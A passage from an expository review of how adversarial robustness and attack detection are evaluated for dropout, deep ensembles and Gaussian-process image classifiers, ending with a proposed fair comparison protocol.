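The attack failed on 381 of 1,000 digits, which could mean that the hybrid is robust or that the logits reconstructed from its probabilities gave the attack poor gradients.

The attack had no limit on the size of the change, and Carlini and colleagues point out that such an attack should always succeed, if only by turning the picture into a real example of another class. On MNIST, the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. The hybrid labelled 99.3% of clean digits correctly, so for practically every digit there is some other image that it labels differently. The 381 failures therefore show that the search missed images that existed. They don't show how far away the nearest ones were, and these could still have been unusually distant if the model was robust.

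Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the mean or median distance for an unlimited attack rather than its success rate. The median can be calculated even though the attack failed on 381 of the 1,000 digits. If each failure counts as farther away than any success, the median is about the 81st percentile of the 619 successful distances. This is an upper bound, because a better search could only find closer images.

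The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, would help show whether the Carlini–Wagner attack was limited by its gradients. It starts from an image that has a wrong label and moves it towards the original, keeping the label wrong. It needs only the predicted label, so the hybrid's flat probabilities don't affect it. If it found wrongly labelled images much closer to the originals than the Carlini–Wagner attack did, the gradients were the problem.

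Gradient-free attacks are a less reliable check for dropout. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best of these attacks did poorly against randomized models, so a failed attack could make dropout look robust when it isn't. They suggest testing the attack with the randomness fixed first. If it can't fool a dropout network with one fixed mask, it is probably faulty, and the researcher should repair it before making the masks random again.

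### Different networks and budgets

The base network can matter more than the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that reduces each digit to its principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. Keeping 25 components instead of all 784 made a fully connected network almost three times as hard to fool. But an undefended convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool than the defended fully connected one. Applying the same kind of reduction to a convolutional network did not make it any harder to fool.

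In Bradshaw and colleagues' experiment, the Carlini–Wagner attack usually needed larger changes to fool the deeper ordinary network than the shallow one. It generally needed still larger changes to fool the hybrid, which had the shallow base. The comparison with the deeper network therefore shows that depth alone doesn't explain the hybrid's advantage.

Sensoy and colleagues used one architecture for all their methods, but the trained models differed in accuracy. On clean images from five CIFAR-10 classes, the ordinary network labelled 76% correctly, the evidential network 83% and dropout 84%. A curve of accuracy against attack size therefore starts 8 points lower for the ordinary network than for dropout.

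Sensoy and colleagues left deep ensembles out of their attack test because the ensembles had trained on adversarial images. This reason is sound, since both the training and the test used FGSM, and Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack for both is likely to overestimate robustness. But Sensoy and colleagues could have trained an ensemble without the adversarial step, which is optional. It would be better still to train every method both with and without the step, to separate the effect of having several networks from the effect of training on attacks.

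The amount of training data differs widely between studies. Grosse and colleagues trained their Gaussian processes on 750 examples, while Bradshaw and colleagues trained their MNIST hybrid on 55,000. If a lack of data limits robustness, as Tramèr argues, the small training sets put Gaussian processes at a disadvantage. Dropout was also at a disadvantage in Smith and Gal's test on cats and dogs, because it was applied only before the last layer and could not vary the features.

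The number of sampled predictions ranges from five in a typical ensemble to 100 dropout passes in some studies. Smaller samples make the scores noisier and reduce the softmax variance, which averages $(T-1)/T$ of its true value for $T$ samples, or 80% with five and 97% with 30. A threshold chosen for dropout would therefore miss some adversarial images if applied unchanged to an ensemble.

Equal numbers of samples would not make the estimates equally good. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, treat epistemic uncertainty as an average of disagreement over all the networks that fit the training data. Their bound on the expected squared error of a sampled estimate is

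$$\frac{4c^2}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. The constant $c$ is large if the sampling method rarely draws networks that fit the data well and also disagree strongly about the image. If dropout never draws such a network, no finite $c$ exists, and more passes only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Schweighofer and colleagues expect ensembles to have the same weakness, because gradient descent tends to find networks that rely on the same features of the input.

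For each test image, the proposed method searches for a network that fits the training data but contradicts the original prediction. A comparison with a five-member ensemble is fair only if it includes the extra optimisation this search requires.

### Scores, failed attacks and negatives

Feinman and colleagues scored dropout by its variance, while Feng and colleagues used predictive entropy, so the choice of score could explain part of the difference between their results. Sensoy and colleagues used entropy for every method, although their network produces its own measure of uncertainty. This treats the methods alike in one respect but ignores the disagreement between samples, which might have been dropout's most useful signal. Reporting several scores for each method and naming the main one before running the test is safer, because choosing the best score afterwards favors the method with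 the most scores.

A single adjustable parameter can also change the ranking. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Bradshaw and colleagues' ordinary network had an average log likelihood of −1.235. The hybrid did worse (−1.612) with its parameter $\beta$ fixed at 0.001, but better (−1.09) when it learned $\beta$ from the data. The ordinary network had no comparable parameter to adjust its confidence. Dividing its logits by a constant fitted on a separate set of clean images would have provided one.

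Counting failed attacks as adversarial can bias a result in either direction. In Smith and Gal's test, it made mutual information look slightly useful against FGSM. In Bagnall and colleagues' oblivious attack on MNIST, it made the ensemble look worse than it was, because the ensemble still correctly labelled most of the images that the detector missed. The share of images that the system accepts and mislabels is more useful, since it counts only the attacks that do harm.

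The choice of non-adversarial test images can change a detector's false-positive rate by more than a factor of ten. Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble rejected 0.9% of clean digits and 30.4% of noisy ones. If half the non-adversarial images are noisy, its false-positive rate rises to 15.7%, which makes it look much worse than a detector tested only on clean images. Carlini and colleagues note that some systems can reject noisy pictures while others must still label them, so experimenters should report the two rates separately.

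The dropout detectors of Feinman and of Tuna had a further advantage over Bradshaw's hybrid because they were trained on attacks and it was not. The performance of a trained detector can depend heavily on the attack used. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, a detector by Metzen and colleagues, which learns to recognise attacks from a network's inner layers, caught 99% of images from FGSM or JSMA. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images.

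### Handwritten digits and hard photographs

MNIST makes some detectors look much better than they are. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits make more use of the last principal components than natural digits do, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed it. The difference arises because the last 74 components lie mostly in the digits' blank border, where pixels are nearly always zero in real digits and slightly positive in attacked ones. An attacker could avoid this difference by leaving the border unchanged. The same test showed no difference between natural and attacked images on CIFAR-10, which has no blank border.

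Kernel methods seem to do especially well on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner mention earlier work in which a classifier with an RBF kernel resisted attacks on MNIST, and Feinman and colleagues' density score, which relies on a similar kernel, did much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Much of the favourable evidence for Gaussian processes also comes from using an RBF kernel on MNIST, so they would probably do worse on photographs than this evidence suggests.

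Schweighofer and colleagues used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are confusingly called "natural adversarial examples". A method that is uncertain about these photographs may still be confident about an image that an attacker has optimised. The paper's term "adversarial models" adds to the confusion because it refers to networks, not images.

### One attack in a thousand images

Experiments often use about as many attacked images as clean ones, but attacks on a working system may be rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. The share of alarms that are real is then

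$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019,$$

or about 1.9%. In a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean images, 95% of its alarms would be real.

Two detectors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness. On a balanced test set, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch 20% of the attacks with no false alarms, which could be useful, while another with the same accuracy might catch every attack but reject 80% of clean images, which would make the system unusable. Carlini and Wagner therefore suggest reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

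If one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, only 8.7% of its alarms will be real. To make half of them real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A rate that low is hard to measure on CIFAR-10, because its 10,000 clean test images would produce only about ten false alarms, and chance could easily make that five or fifteen.

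### A fair protocol

A fair test would use one base network and one training set to build a dropout version, an ensemble and a version with a Gaussian-process head. It would include the plain network as a baseline and train every version both with and without adversarial images. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

The methods can't easily have equal compute in both training and prediction, because only the ensemble needs several training runs. One solution is to equalize prediction compute at, say, five passes. The ensemble would then have five members, dropout would use five masks, and the Gaussian-process head would sit on a single network that takes about five times as much computation. A second comparison would equalize training compute, to show whether the ranking depends on which of the two is equal.

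Every version would report predictive entropy and mutual information. The experimenter would set each threshold using only separate clean images, at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

Against every method, the attacker would seek a wrong label with an uncertainty score below the threshold, but would need a different gradient for each.

| Method | Gradient for the attack | Check that the attack works |
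|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Average over many masks at each step, with new masks for the final test | It succeeds when one mask stays fixed |
| Deep ensemble | Exact gradient of the averaged prediction | It succeeds on each member alone |
| Gaussian-process head | Gradient of the class functions' means and variances, since probabilities can go flat | It succeeds on the same network with an ordinary last layer |

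Giving each attack the same number of steps would not make the attacks equally strong. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. On CIFAR-10 with a size limit of 8/255, they expect this to take up to 100 or 1,000 steps, whereas each stage of Feng and colleagues' PGD+ uses 40. Carlini and colleagues also recommend using at least ten random starting points and raising the size limit until the attack always succeeds.

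They recommend combining the attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a system on the first 50 of 100 images and another on the last 50. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all 100. The protocol would therefore count an image as a failure of the defence if any attack, including one transferred from the other versions, gets the system to accept it with a wrong label. Dropout needs an extra rule about repeated attempts, because an image that the detector rejects once may pass with new masks.

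Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. They also want researchers to publish their code and trained networks so others can look for mistakes. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because the code was not public.

No study discussed so far meets these conditions for all three methods. Feng and colleagues came closest. They ran the same attacks on four Bayesian methods, but left out ensembles and Gaussian-process heads and didn't report detection at a fixed low false-positive rate. Yumlembam and colleagues tested dropout and a Gaussian process on one classifier, but only with attacks that ignored the detector. The 2020 SNGP paper timed dropout, an ensemble and a Gaussian-process head on the same Wide ResNet, so building matched versions is practical. None of these studies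 measured detection on a classifier in everyday use, so they don't estimate how often such classifiers are attacked or how many ordinary pictures a detector would reject.
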